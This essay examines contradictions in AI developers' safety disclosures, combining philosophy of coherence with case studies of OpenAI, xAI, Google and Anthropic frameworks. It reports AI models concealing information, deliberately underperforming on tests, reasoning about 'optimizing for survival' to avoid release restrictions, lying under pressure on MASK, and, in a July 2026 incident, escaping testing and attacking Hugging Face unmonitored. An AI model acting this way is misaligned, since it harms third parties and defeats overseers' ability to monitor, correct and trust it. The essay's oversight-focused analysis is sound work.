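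In 1965 Makinson suggested that each of the author's beliefs is rational but the collection is not, so an author who wants a rational collection has to change it. In 2012 he proposed that people may tolerate a known inconsistency when the smallest group of conflicting beliefs is large and removing the conflict would take a lot of effort. On this view, someone who has written a long book should keep rechecking it, but only while the time and energy required remain bearable. A conflict among three claims is too small to meet the first condition. It will usually fail the second as well, because the developer can look up its own policy, test results and release records. A developer that leaves such a conflict in place after someone has pointed it out therefore can't use the preface paradox as a defence.

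### Whether agreement is evidence of truth

A contradiction proves that something is false. Some philosophers also defend a version of the idea that the absence of contradictions is evidence of truth, but they require coherence, which is more than consistency. BonJour's argument starts from an old problem. Every belief seems to need a reason, which needs a further reason, and so on without end. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, BonJour answered that a whole system of beliefs is justified first, if it is coherent enough, and individual beliefs are justified by being part of it.

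A coherent system of beliefs can still be false, so BonJour gave a special role to beliefs that arise spontaneously, such as those a person forms when looking around a room. He argued that if a system keeps taking in such beliefs and stays coherent over a long period, the best explanation is that it is roughly accurate, since observations would keep contradicting a false one. By the same reasoning, a risk assessment that still fits the evidence after a year of incidents and outside tests deserves more trust than one that was merely consistent when published.

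In 1994 Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued that making a set of beliefs more coherent can make it less likely that all of them are true. Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, retells their detective story. A detective has strong evidence that Mr Dunnit committed a murder, but a credible witness reports seeing him two hundred miles away at the time. The detective then finds good evidence that Dunnit has an identical twin. Adding the twin makes the detective's beliefs fit together much better, but it also adds another belief that could be false. If the original beliefs had a 40% chance of all being true, and the twin's existence was 80% likely given the rest, the larger set has only a 32% chance.

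A developer that explains away a mismatch is in a similar position. If it says that the two figures come from different versions of the model, that may be true and would reconcile the documents, but it is also a new claim for the auditor to check.

Merricks (1995), in *On Behalf of the Coherentist*, accepts Klein and Warfield's proof but points out that it applies to the system as a whole. The detective mainly wants to know whether Dunnit did it, and discovering a twin makes that more likely. Cross (1999), in *Coherence and truth conducive justification*, argues that the proof doesn't damage BonJour's theory either. Olsson objects that Klein and Warfield calculate with propositions in the abstract, when the interesting question is about propositions that somebody actually believes. A well-composed novel may be more coherent than reality and is still usually untrue, so whether coherence indicates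 truth depends on how the claims came to be made.

Agreement among unreliable witnesses can be strong evidence, because independent witnesses who are wrong will rarely pick the same wrong person. Suppose a robbery has ten equally likely suspects, and each witness names the culprit 40% of the time and otherwise names one of the other nine at random. If one witness names Steve, the probability that he did it is 40%. If a second witness independently names him too, it rises to 80%, and a third raises it to 96%.

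The calculation fails if the second witness merely repeats the first, in which case the probability stays at 40%. It also fails if the witnesses pick names at random, because the probability for Steve then stays at 10% no matter how many of them name him. Poston (2021) reports in *Coherence & Confirmation* that philosophers commonly draw this second lesson from a group of results called the impossibility theorems, concluding that agreement between reports adds nothing unless each report supports the claim on its own.

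Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proved one of those theorems in 2003. They showed that no general ranking of sets by coherence can guarantee that the more coherent set is more likely to be true, even when the sources are independent and equally reliable and the sets were equally probable to begin with. For some pairs of sets, which one is more probable depends on how reliable the sources are. Olsson concludes that coherence supports truth only in a very weak sense, if at all. These results rule out a general coherence score that an auditor could read as a score for truth, but they don't undermine the witness example, in which everybody names the same man.

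One company's documents are seldom even independent of each other. A system card and a risk report often rely on the same tests, and at Anthropic the chief executive who approves the risk reports also proposes changes to the safety policy. When two such documents agree, the second may add no new evidence. An outside evaluator who runs new tests adds more than one who reviews the developer's results, though a reviewer can still catch reasoning errors. A company can also easily keep its documents consistent by making claims too vague to conflict with anything.

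If two documents contradict each other, at least one is wrong, whether or not they were written independently. Inferring that the rest of a document is unreliable is a further step. Lawyers often make this inference about inconsistent witnesses, and psychologists have tested it.

### How a group can contradict itself

The preface paradox concerns a single author, but committees write and approve many disclosures. Suppose three reviewers have to decide whether a model is safe to release. They agree that it is safe if the test was adequate and the result was below the threshold, and not otherwise. They vote as follows:

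| | The test was adequate | The result was below the threshold | Safe to release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewer 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every reviewer is consistent, but majorities accept both conditions for release and reject the conclusion that follows from them, because a different pair of reviewers makes up each majority. If the company published the three majority findings along with the agreed rule, the four claims would form a minimal conflict, even though no reviewer had lied or reasoned badly.

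Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting rule can guarantee complete and consistent group judgements if it has to work for every combination of consistent individual views, treat all members equally, and settle each question in the same way using only the votes on that question.

A committee can avoid the contradiction by giving up one of those conditions. It could vote only on the test and the result, then derive the conclusion from those votes, but it would release a model that two of its three members consider unsafe. Or it could vote only on the conclusion and hold the model back, but it would have no agreed reason to give, because a majority thinks the test was adequate and a majority thinks the result was below the threshold. Both procedures produce consistent documents but opposite decisions. An auditor who sees only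 the published findings can't tell that the choice of procedure determined the decision.

Such splits needn't be rare. A reviewer can answer the first two questions in four ways. If each of three reviewers were equally likely to give any of the four, independently of the others, the contradiction would arise in 6 of the 64 combinations, or about 9% of the time. With a very large committee, the figure would approach 25%. Real reviewers look at the same evidence and discuss it, so these numbers are only illustrations. The same kind of conflict can arise without a formal vote if one committee decides whether the test was adequate, another interprets the result and a third decides on the release.

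### Different statements for different audiences

In *The Organization of Hypocrisy* (1989), the Swedish organisation theorist Nils Brunsson described a less innocent source of contradictions. Organisations depend on groups that want incompatible things. Brunsson argued that organisations often cope by satisfying one group with what they say, another with what they decide and a third with what they do. An AI developer, for example, might promise regulators a long period of testing and customers an early release.

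In Brunsson's account, an organisation can contradict itself without anyone lying. The staff who write to regulators may sincerely intend to test for months, while the sales team sincerely intends to ship in weeks. In later work, he also argued that talk can make the opposite action easier, because a group that has been reassured may press less hard for results. If so, the mismatch is useful to the organisation, which has little reason to remove it.

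One contradiction isn't enough to tell organised hypocrisy from an honest mistake, but a series of them might be. Honest slips should sometimes make the developer look worse than it is, whereas organised hypocrisy should produce statements that each suit their own audience. If slips were equally likely to go either way, the chance that ten in a row would flatter the developer would be 1 in 1,024. That calculation works only if the auditor collected the contradictions without regard to their direction, and critics naturally look for the flattering ones. Zhu's finding that developers left weakened commitments unmentioned more often than strengthened ones is evidence of this kind, though it concerns omissions rather than contradictions and could have other explanations.

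How a developer responds when told of a contradiction is also informative. Anthropic corrected the token limit in its Opus 4.8 system card within six days, as one would expect after an honest error. A developer that acknowledges a conflict and then repeats both statements to their original audiences is harder to excuse. Internal messages could settle the matter more directly if they showed that someone had compared the two statements and decided to keep both.

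## A case in detail: OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and its safety framework

In early February 2026, OpenAI released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. Within days, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused the company of breaking its own safety framework, and OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. Both documents in dispute are public, so an outsider can work through the accusation claim by claim.

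The disputed rule comes from a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of the company's safety framework. The table sets High and Critical thresholds for biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities. A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by carrying out entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. The table requires safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use of such a model. The worry is that a model that is good at hacking could get past the monitors and sealed-off computing environments that OpenAI uses to control it.

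The facts about the model come mostly from OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), dated February 5. Together, the two documents and OpenAI's public statements supply five claims:

| Claim | What follows if only this claim is false |
|---|---|
| The framework requires misalignment safeguards whenever OpenAI uses a High cyber model internally on a large scale. | OpenAI may have owed no extra safeguards for this model. |
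| GPT-5.3-Codex counts as High in cybersecurity. | The requirement did not cover this model. |
| OpenAI's internal monitoring falls short of the required standard. | The monitoring was enough. |
| OpenAI uses GPT-5.3-Codex internally on a large scale. | The requirement did not apply yet. |
| OpenAI follows its framework. | OpenAI broke its own rule. |

These five claims can all be true together, although they look contradictory. Monitoring is only one way to guard against a misaligned model, and OpenAI could have met the requirement in another way. The claims conflict only if no other safeguard met the standard, a claim that appears in neither document. Adding it as a sixth claim produces a minimal conflict.

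### How well the documents support each claim

OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex reached the High threshold, but treated it as High because it couldn't rule that out. OpenAI wrote in the card that this rating was "activating the associated safeguards", and called those safeguards "a necessary precaution". Those statements rule out a defense that someone might otherwise offer, that the requirement covers only models that really are High.

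OpenAI's monitoring system reviews the model's activity after the fact, so it can't stop harm as it happens. The company acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal use, which would describe its safeguards and the remaining risk. It did prepare a Safeguards Report on cybersecurity for this release, and its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, found those safeguards sufficient. However, OpenAI wrote that its cybersecurity work had so far focused mainly on misuse by people. A reader who saw only the committee's finding could easily assume that the safeguards were also sufficient against misalignment.

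The claim that OpenAI used the model internally on a large scale has the weakest support. OpenAI mentions "internally deployed models such as GPT-5.3-Codex" and describes a "large-scale monitoring system" that covers its staff's use of Codex, its coding tool. It is reasonable to infer from this that OpenAI, which writes software, used its new coding model heavily. But OpenAI gave no figures, and the framework does not define "large-scale". If only a small team had been using the model in February, there would be no contradiction.

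We have OpenAI's word that it follows its framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the model had "completed our full testing and governance process".

That leaves the hidden premise. An appendix to the framework lists five arguments that OpenAI can use, alone or together, to show that it has dealt with the risk from a misaligned model:

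- The model can't carry out tasks autonomously.
- The model reliably applies human values, even in new situations.
- The model reliably follows instructions, and the instructions rule out severe harm.
- People and other AI systems oversee the model well enough to stop harm.
- The model lacks the access or permissions it would need to do harm.

The admission about monitoring undermines only the argument from oversight. OpenAI could have tried the argument from values, since its monitoring gave some sign of "a low propensity for misalignment". But the framework requires "sufficiently minimal indications" of deception or scheming, and the card also includes contrary evidence. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found low but non-zero rates of covert action, in which the model concealed or misrepresented important information. It also found that the model sometimes deliberately underperformed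 on tests, and that in some cases its reasoning mentioned "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its release. OpenAI and its critics could reasonably disagree about whether these indications are minimal enough.

The card has little information about the model's access inside the company. It describes Codex's default restrictions, such as no network access, but those descriptions concern the product, and users can turn network access on.

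OpenAI's reply is the best evidence for the hidden premise. If OpenAI had met the requirement another way, it would probably have said so. Instead, it argued that the requirement didn't apply. This evidence isn't conclusive, because companies sometimes give whichever answer is simplest to explain. Records that could settle the question probably exist, because under the framework OpenAI documents the reports that go to the Safety Advisory Group and the group's reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary.

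### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI's answer removes the first claim in the table. In a note in the card, the company wrote that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was "ambiguous". The wording could suggest that any internal use of a High cyber model requires misalignment safeguards. OpenAI meant that a model needs them when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, and it promised to make this more explicit in future versions.

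The framework defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, enough to cause serious harm such as a cyberattack. The definition includes tricking people where the plan requires it. OpenAI's spokesperson told Nolan that GPT-5.3-Codex "did not demonstrate" this ability in proxy evaluations, which test something related, and that internal experts had confirmed the finding.

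The Midas Project disagreed, arguing that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked the necessary autonomy, since a less advanced OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that the company should have clarified any unclear rules before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". The dispute mattered more than usual because a California law, SB 53, had begun to require large developers to follow their published frameworks.

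OpenAI's reading has some support in the framework's text. In the table, the column next to the requirement lists two risks for a High cyber model. The first is that people will use it to launch more attacks. The second is that the model will get past OpenAI's own controls, and its description begins "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". The safeguards column is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", so it makes sense to match the misalignment safeguards with the second risk and apply the same condition to them.

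The uncertainty about this requirement also predates the 2026 dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. An outside commentator who summarised the framework when it came out in April 2025 wrote "probably" beside the requirement, ten months before anyone had a reason to take sides over the model.

Other parts of the framework make OpenAI's reading less plausible. The cybersecurity requirement states no condition. A second table, which covers abilities that OpenAI is still learning to measure, already lists a misalignment report as the response to a model that has long-range autonomy and is High in any area. If the cybersecurity requirement applied only to models with long-range autonomy, it would mostly repeat that entry. OpenAI could answer that the second table lists only "potential" responses and the first table makes one of them mandatory.

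The appendix is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's reading. The first of its five arguments is that the model can't act autonomously, which OpenAI is supposed to support with tests of long-range autonomy. On OpenAI's reading, the safeguards are needed only for a model that has long-range autonomy. The argument would then be almost useless, because any model that needed the safeguards would have the autonomy the tests are meant to rule out. On the critics' reading, the argument has an obvious purpose, because it lets OpenAI use a High model widely once tests have shown that the model can't act alone for long.

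This disagreement matters mainly when the tests are poor. If good tests showed that a model clearly lacked long-range autonomy, it would need no further safeguards on either reading. When the tests are poor, the critics' reading still requires OpenAI to show that the model lacks the ability before using it widely. OpenAI reads the requirement as beginning only when the model has the ability, so a lack of evidence favours the company.

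The critics are more convincing about what the published text requires, though OpenAI may still be telling the truth about what it meant. Outsiders can't check that directly, but early drafts of the table, or internal guidance from before the model was ready, would be much better evidence than a note published with the release.

### Whether the card's statements about autonomy fit together

Since OpenAI's answer depends on the model's lack of long-range autonomy, the next step is to see what OpenAI wrote about that in the card. Three statements matter:

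- In simulated attacks on computer networks, the model's results suggest "improved long-horizon autonomy".
- OpenAI does not yet have evidence that the model has the long-range autonomy that the risk scenario would require.
- OpenAI does not have robust tests for long-range autonomy, or a settled threshold for it, and has relied on proxies.

The claims can all be true at once. A model can improve at working alone and still fall short of what a serious attack would take, and a company without robust tests may well have no evidence of the ability.

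But the third statement makes the second much less reassuring. Suppose an auditor initially thinks there is a 30% chance that the model has long-range autonomy. If a test that would detect the ability 95% of the time finds nothing, the chance falls to about 2%. If the test would detect it only half the time, the chance falls to about 18%. (Both figures assume the test never raises a false alarm.) In either case, the company could truthfully report that it had found no evidence.

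The rest of the card has evidence on both sides. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of the 15 simulated attacks, compared with 8 for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. A US government testing centre observed that the model kept making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours of analysis. But when Irregular, a security company, tested it on challenges that require planning and carrying out attacks in several stages, it solved none. In Irregular's other tests, the model often gave up or asked for hints despite instructions not to. Irregular's results support OpenAI, because long-range autonomy means carrying out a plan without help.

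OpenAI also handled uncertainty about autonomy differently from uncertainty about hacking. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule out that the model was that capable. For AI self-improvement, it said its tests could rule out High. For long-range autonomy, it said it didn't yet have evidence of the ability, but didn't say whether it could rule it out. Under the cautious standard it used for hacking, OpenAI would probably have had to assume that the model might have long-range autonomy.

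This is more awkward because the definitions of High cybersecurity capability and long-range autonomy overlap heavily. A model can be High in cybersecurity by automating an entire attack on a reasonably well-defended target, and OpenAI wrote that it couldn't rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex could do this. Long-range autonomy means being able to carry out something like a cyberattack without human direction. The two abilities aren't identical, because long-range autonomy also covers tricking people when necessary, but a company that can't rule out the first has little basis for confidence that its model lacks the second.

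Apollo's findings support the same conclusion. In its tests, the model scored 0.88 out of 1 at sabotaging AI research when told to, up from 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex. The tasks were short and took place in a sealed environment, so they are weak evidence about long-range autonomy. Apollo nevertheless cautioned that such gains may reduce confidence in safety arguments that rest mainly on what a model can't do. OpenAI's answer to the Midas Project is one such argument.

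OpenAI's clarification therefore removes the original contradiction, but it does so by adding a claim that needs its own evidence, and the card provides little.

### The Hugging Face incident

Autonomy became an issue again within six months. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*, Nolan (2026) writes that two OpenAI models under test acted autonomously against another AI company, Hugging Face, in July 2026, reportedly for days. One was the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a more capable unreleased model.

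OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High in cybersecurity. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, argued that the company could no longer give its February answer, because the models involved clearly had long-range autonomy. He asked where the misalignment safeguards were.

The incident makes it much harder for OpenAI to argue that its newer models lack autonomy. It doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy in February, since the models in July were newer and at least one was more capable. It also doesn't fully repeat the February contradiction, because the framework's requirement concerns large-scale internal deployment, and a test run may not count. OpenAI had also had five months to improve the monitoring it described in February.

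OpenAI's next disclosures did show gaps in that monitoring. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said that its earlier monitoring had focused on internal deployments and major training runs, which it considered the riskiest, and did not cover every use of models with tools. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported that nobody was monitoring the model that escaped. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

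This statement and the one in the February card can both be accurate, though they might seem to contradict each other. In February, OpenAI described monitoring that covered "all internal Codex usage using standard scaffolds". A scaffold is the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through a task in steps. The February statement is limited to internal use, to Codex, and to standard scaffolds, so an unreleased model taking a cybersecurity test may well have fallen outside it. The two statements also have different dates.

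Still, an ordinary reader would have had trouble working out from the February card how much activity went unmonitored. A technical phrase limits the strong word "all", and OpenAI did not estimate how much of its models' work took place outside standard scaffolds. By November, OpenAI's description was broader. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reported that OpenAI now monitors all internal uses that involve tools.

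### The Critical threshold

The incident also started a second dispute, over whether OpenAI's models had passed the framework's higher threshold. Under the framework, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can either find previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. The framework then requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

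Calvin told Nolan that the unreleased model looked "awfully like" it met the definition. Johnston agreed that a plain reading pointed that way, but he thought OpenAI could argue that the flaws in the July incident weren't severe enough to count as "all severity levels". That argument would address only the first condition. The second has no such phrase, though what makes an attack new is also debatable. When Nolan asked OpenAI whether the models were Critical, it didn't answer directly and promised a technical report.

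OpenAI gave a partial answer on August 7 in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It said it had assessed its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High rather than Critical. It also said it could not rule out Critical capability in an upcoming model, Astra, which had played no part in the Hugging Face incident. It did not separately mention the other model from the incident.

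OpenAI then slowed its work on Astra by pausing the activities that didn't yet meet stricter security controls. By August 18 it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold. Smaller-scale training continued. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, announced that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, the first OpenAI model to do so, and that the large run had restarted on August 28.

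Whether this conflicts with "halt further development" depends on several further claims. There is a contradiction if all of these are true:

- The framework requires OpenAI to halt development of any Critical model until it has specified safeguards to a Critical standard.
- Astra was already Critical in August.
- OpenAI kept developing Astra in August.
- OpenAI had not yet specified those safeguards.
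- OpenAI followed its framework.

OpenAI could deny that it broke the rule in at least two ways. It could argue that the obligation starts when it decides that a model is Critical, a decision it announced only in September. That argument seems inconsistent with what it did in February, when it applied the High safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex because it couldn't rule out a High rating. Or it could argue that the stricter controls it introduced in August were the specified safeguards, so work that met them could continue. This second argument is more plausible, but the framework describes only the High standard in detail, so outsiders can't check the August controls against an earlier description of the Critical standard.

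In April 2025, OpenAI wrote in the framework that it expected to update the document again before any of its models reached a Critical level. As far as the public record shows, Astra reached that level before OpenAI made such an update. This isn't a contradiction either, because OpenAI stated an expectation and not a promise, but someone relying on that statement in 2025 would have expected the Critical safeguards to be public before a Critical model existed.

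### The rewrite and the lawsuit

On August 18 OpenAI announced that it would "evolve" the framework to cover training as well as release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* described this as a rewrite already in progress. Reports differed on who was left to do it. The Next Web reported that OpenAI had dissolved its preparedness team in July, but *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) noted that the company disputes this and says the team remains.

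OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by early December 2026. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* gave some early guidelines for documenting the safety of training runs and said the company was still working on a framework to codify them. In November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* described OpenAI's safeguards at each stage from research to public release. Neither replaces the safety framework, though a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* has covered OpenAI's legal duties since May. The February note's promise of clearer wording on long-range autonomy therefore still seems unfulfilled after ten months.

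This delay makes auditing harder. Anyone checking OpenAI's conduct in late 2026 has to combine the 2025 text with a clarification in a system card and several blog posts. Each newer statement may replace part of the framework, add to it or simply describe current practice, and OpenAI hasn't always made clear which.

In February the California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny any investigation into GPT-5.3-Codex, and it does not appear to have brought a public case about that model since. On November 16 Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a lawsuit against OpenAI over the July incident. The suit also accuses the company of stonewalling state investigations, according to Johnson (2026) in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, and of making deceptive safety claims, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public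 nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws in its caption, but not SB 53. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but missed signs for weeks that its AI agents had escaped the testing environment. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

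If the state can prove that OpenAI gave such an assurance, the contradiction will be simpler than the one in February, since constant oversight is hard to reconcile with weeks of missed signs. The February card would not be enough to prove the assurance, because OpenAI's statement there covers only Codex use with standard scaffolds, and the company admitted in the same paragraph that its monitoring couldn't prevent harm.

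### What one case can establish

The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute shows that a conflict among six claims can arise from real disclosures, at least on the critics' reading of the framework. It can't show how often this happens, since similar conflicts may have gone unnoticed. This one is well known because critics noticed it and OpenAI answered them. The case also doesn't show that anyone at OpenAI meant to mislead.

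This case is also poor evidence that such conflicts are hard to find. OpenAI put its admission about monitoring and its note about the ambiguous wording in the same section of the card, so critics mainly had to read that section alongside one row of a table.

That openness also made OpenAI easier to criticise. If the company had left out the sentence about its monitoring, its remaining claims would have been consistent and the Midas Project would have had a weaker case, but the safeguards would have been no better. Ranking developers by the number of contradictions in their documents would therefore favour those that disclose the least.

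## Other documented cases at xAI, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI

The contradiction that critics saw in OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex documents depended on six claims, one of which appeared in neither document. The contradiction in documents from xAI, which makes the Grok models, depends on only three.

### xAI's limit on lying

In August 2025, xAI (2025) published a *Risk Management Framework* that required "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2" on MASK before a model could be deployed. MASK is a set of 1,000 questions that tests whether a model lies under pressure. The tester puts the model in a situation that rewards a false answer, then asks about the same fact in a neutral setting. In one item, the model plays a marketing assistant at the San Diego Zoo, and a possible visitor asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. An answer counts as a lie if it explicitly contradicts a belief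 the model holds consistently.

Six days later came xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), which gives a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. The conflict needs these claims:

- xAI deploys a model only if it lies on fewer than half of the MASK questions.
- Grok Code Fast 1 lied on 71.9% of them.
- xAI deployed Grok Code Fast 1.

This case has the same form as the example of the rule, the rating and the release, but there is little doubt about the score or the release because xAI reported both itself. Either xAI broke the rule, or the rule required less than it seemed to.

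xAI's explanation was about scope. It had built the model for coding and didn't expect people to use it widely as a general assistant, so the result did "not currently pose serious concerns". But the published rule has no exception for coding models. Earlier in the same card, xAI wrote that the model "can be used as a general-purpose chat model" and gave this as its reason for running the usual tests. Both statements can be true, since people can use a model in a way that few of them do. Still, it is odd to run a test because of a possible use and then set the result aside because that use is unlikely. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article setting out the Midas Project's findings, adds that the danger of losing control is arguably greater with a coding agent, not smaller.

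xAI had a better defense available. Near the end of the framework, it wrote that it would balance various factors when deciding on a release, and that for some types of release the benefits might outweigh the risks identified by one benchmark. If that clause covers the MASK limit, the limit is only a default and there is no contradiction. However, xAI didn't cite the clause in the card, or mention the limit at all. Its example of such a release was also much narrower: giving certain trusted parties a model with dangerous hacking skills because it would help defenders more than attackers. Grok Code Fast 1 was available through outside partners and xAI's business interface.

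Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the watchdog AI Lab Watch, noticed the conflict. He told The Information that xAI was breaking its policy and "trying to do so quietly" (*XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*). His criticism is only partly fair, because xAI published the score and a reason for discounting it.

The coding defense did not apply to the next model, Grok 4 Fast, a general model that could either reason before answering or answer directly. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reports that the model gave dishonest answers to 47% of the questions when it reasoned first and 63% when it answered directly. Adding an instruction to be truthful cut those rates to 21% and 54%, which still left the direct mode above the limit. The framework doesn't address whether a model passes if only one of its modes does, though xAI might argue that such a model passes.

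The same card contains a contradiction between just two claims, which comparing claims in pairs would have caught. xAI wrote that instructing a model to be honest in its system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives it) reduces deception, and that it had done this for Grok 4 Fast. A few paragraphs later, it wrote that the deployed system prompt included no explicit instructions to avoid deception. One passage calls the model "Grok 4 Code", so xAI may have reused text from another card. The statements could instead refer to different products, though reused text is the simpler explanation.

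In November, xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) gave dishonesty rates of 49% with reasoning and 46% without, up from 43% for Grok 4. (Gallagher mislabels the 49% as an "honesty rate".) Both figures only just meet the condition. If the questions are like a random sample, a model with a true rate of exactly 50% would score 49% or lower about a quarter of the time. xAI also wrote that honesty training lowers the rate at which Grok 4.1 lies. This is consistent with the rise from Grok 4, because the rate could have been even higher without the training. But the card gives no figure for Grok 4.1 without the training, so readers can't check whether it lowered the rate.

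### How xAI's limit disappeared

In December 2025, xAI (2025) replaced its framework with one written to comply with California's law and kept the MASK limit word for word. The following April, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) gave a much lower dishonesty rate of 27%, but this rate came from "a modified version" of MASK, and xAI didn't describe the changes. It compared the result with a rate of 43% for Grok 4, the same figure it had published in November. Either the older model got the same score on the modified test, or xAI compared scores from two different tests. If a company changes the test a limit is tied to, the limit can become easier or harder to meet even if the number stays the same.

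Another apparent conflict may come from a missing qualifier. xAI gave Grok 4's accuracy on a virology test as 60% in the November card and 55% in the April one. It said in November that it had used only the text questions. The April card has no such note, so xAI may have added questions with images.

Then, in a framework that took effect on June 30, 2026, xAI (2026) dropped the MASK limit. Instead, xAI will release a model only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. To decide, it reviews "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category", but the document doesn't set out any tiers. The same sentence appears in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, where the tiers follow it.

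xAI became SpaceXAI in July, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026). SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) is dated August 12, and its changelog shows that the company corrected the MASK result, among others, on August 17. Such a correction could have created or removed a contradiction under the 2025 frameworks, but under the new framework no MASK score by itself can conflict with a release. An auditor would find fewer contradictions in xAI's documents after June only because xAI had promised less.

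### Google's Deep Think update

On February 12, 2026, Google announced a "major upgrade" to Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini 3 explores several hypotheses before answering. The upgraded mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, and 9to5Google (2026) reported that the ARC Prize Foundation had verified the score. Critics compared it with Gemini 3 Pro's 31.1%, which also appears in The Decoder's *Google Deepmind upgrades Gemini 3 Deep Think for complex science and engineering*.

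That comparison exaggerates the effect of the update, because part of the gap comes from using Deep Think at all. Google had already reported 45.1% for the earlier version of Deep Think, with code execution. The fairer comparison is between 45.1% and 84.6%, which is still a very large gain.

According to Gallagher, Google's safety framework commits the company to evaluations whenever an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". A contradiction would need three claims:

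- Google carries out new evaluations when an update materially increases a model's performance.
- The February update materially increased performance.
- Google released the update without new evaluations.

Google never made the last of these claims. When the Midas Project asked whether it had published new risk evaluations, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. After a follow-up, the spokesperson added that Google had "conducted additional safety evaluations" and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. If Google did conduct them, there is no contradiction, because the commitment Gallagher quotes is to evaluate, and a company can do that without publishing the results. But if the results are unpublished, outsiders have only the spokesperson's word that the additional evaluations took place and what they found.

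The spokesperson's original answer would not have been enough, because the commitment, as quoted, depends on how well the updated system performs, not on which model it runs on. The existing evaluations were presumably those in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), published the previous November. A model can become more capable with more time to reason or better tools. The gap between 31.1% and 45.1% had already shown this, since Google told users to select Gemini 3 Pro to use Deep Think.

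A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this new model, which would mean users had access to an unannounced frontier model for seven days. If so, the spokesperson's statement about the older model was false. The timing and the jump in performance make the inference plausible but don't prove it, because Google could have improved Deep Think and trained a new model in parallel. Google could resolve this by stating which model the February version used and when it ran the additional evaluations.

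An auditor also needs the edition of the framework that applied at the time. For the February release, that was version 3.0, from September 2025. Google published version 3.1 on April 17, and the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* notes that it was the only edition to appear without a press release. Someone who downloaded the latest framework in May could easily have judged the February release against rules published after it.

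### Anthropic's two policies and its promise to pause

In its original *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic promised to put certain safeguards in place or pause if a model reached a certain capability. Just before California's SB 53 took effect, the company published a separate *Frontier Compliance Framework* to satisfy the law. Gallagher describes this document as much thinner, because it defines tiers of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. The detailed promises were therefore voluntary, and the legally binding policy left more to the company's discretion.

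In Zadrozny and Garbayo's terms, the two policies disagree but don't contradict each other, because Anthropic could comply with both by following the stricter one. A contradiction would need another claim, such as that SB 53 bound Anthropic to everything in the voluntary policy. Gallagher doesn't cite such a claim, but a reader who knew the voluntary policy and heard that companies now had to follow their published frameworks could easily have assumed it.

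This case therefore involves two standards for two audiences. There are ordinary reasons to separate them, since a law has its own definitions and a company that might face penalties for missing a voluntary goal has a reason to set easier goals. Gallagher objects that Anthropic treated the law as "an exercise in minimizing its commitments" and that other companies would do the same.

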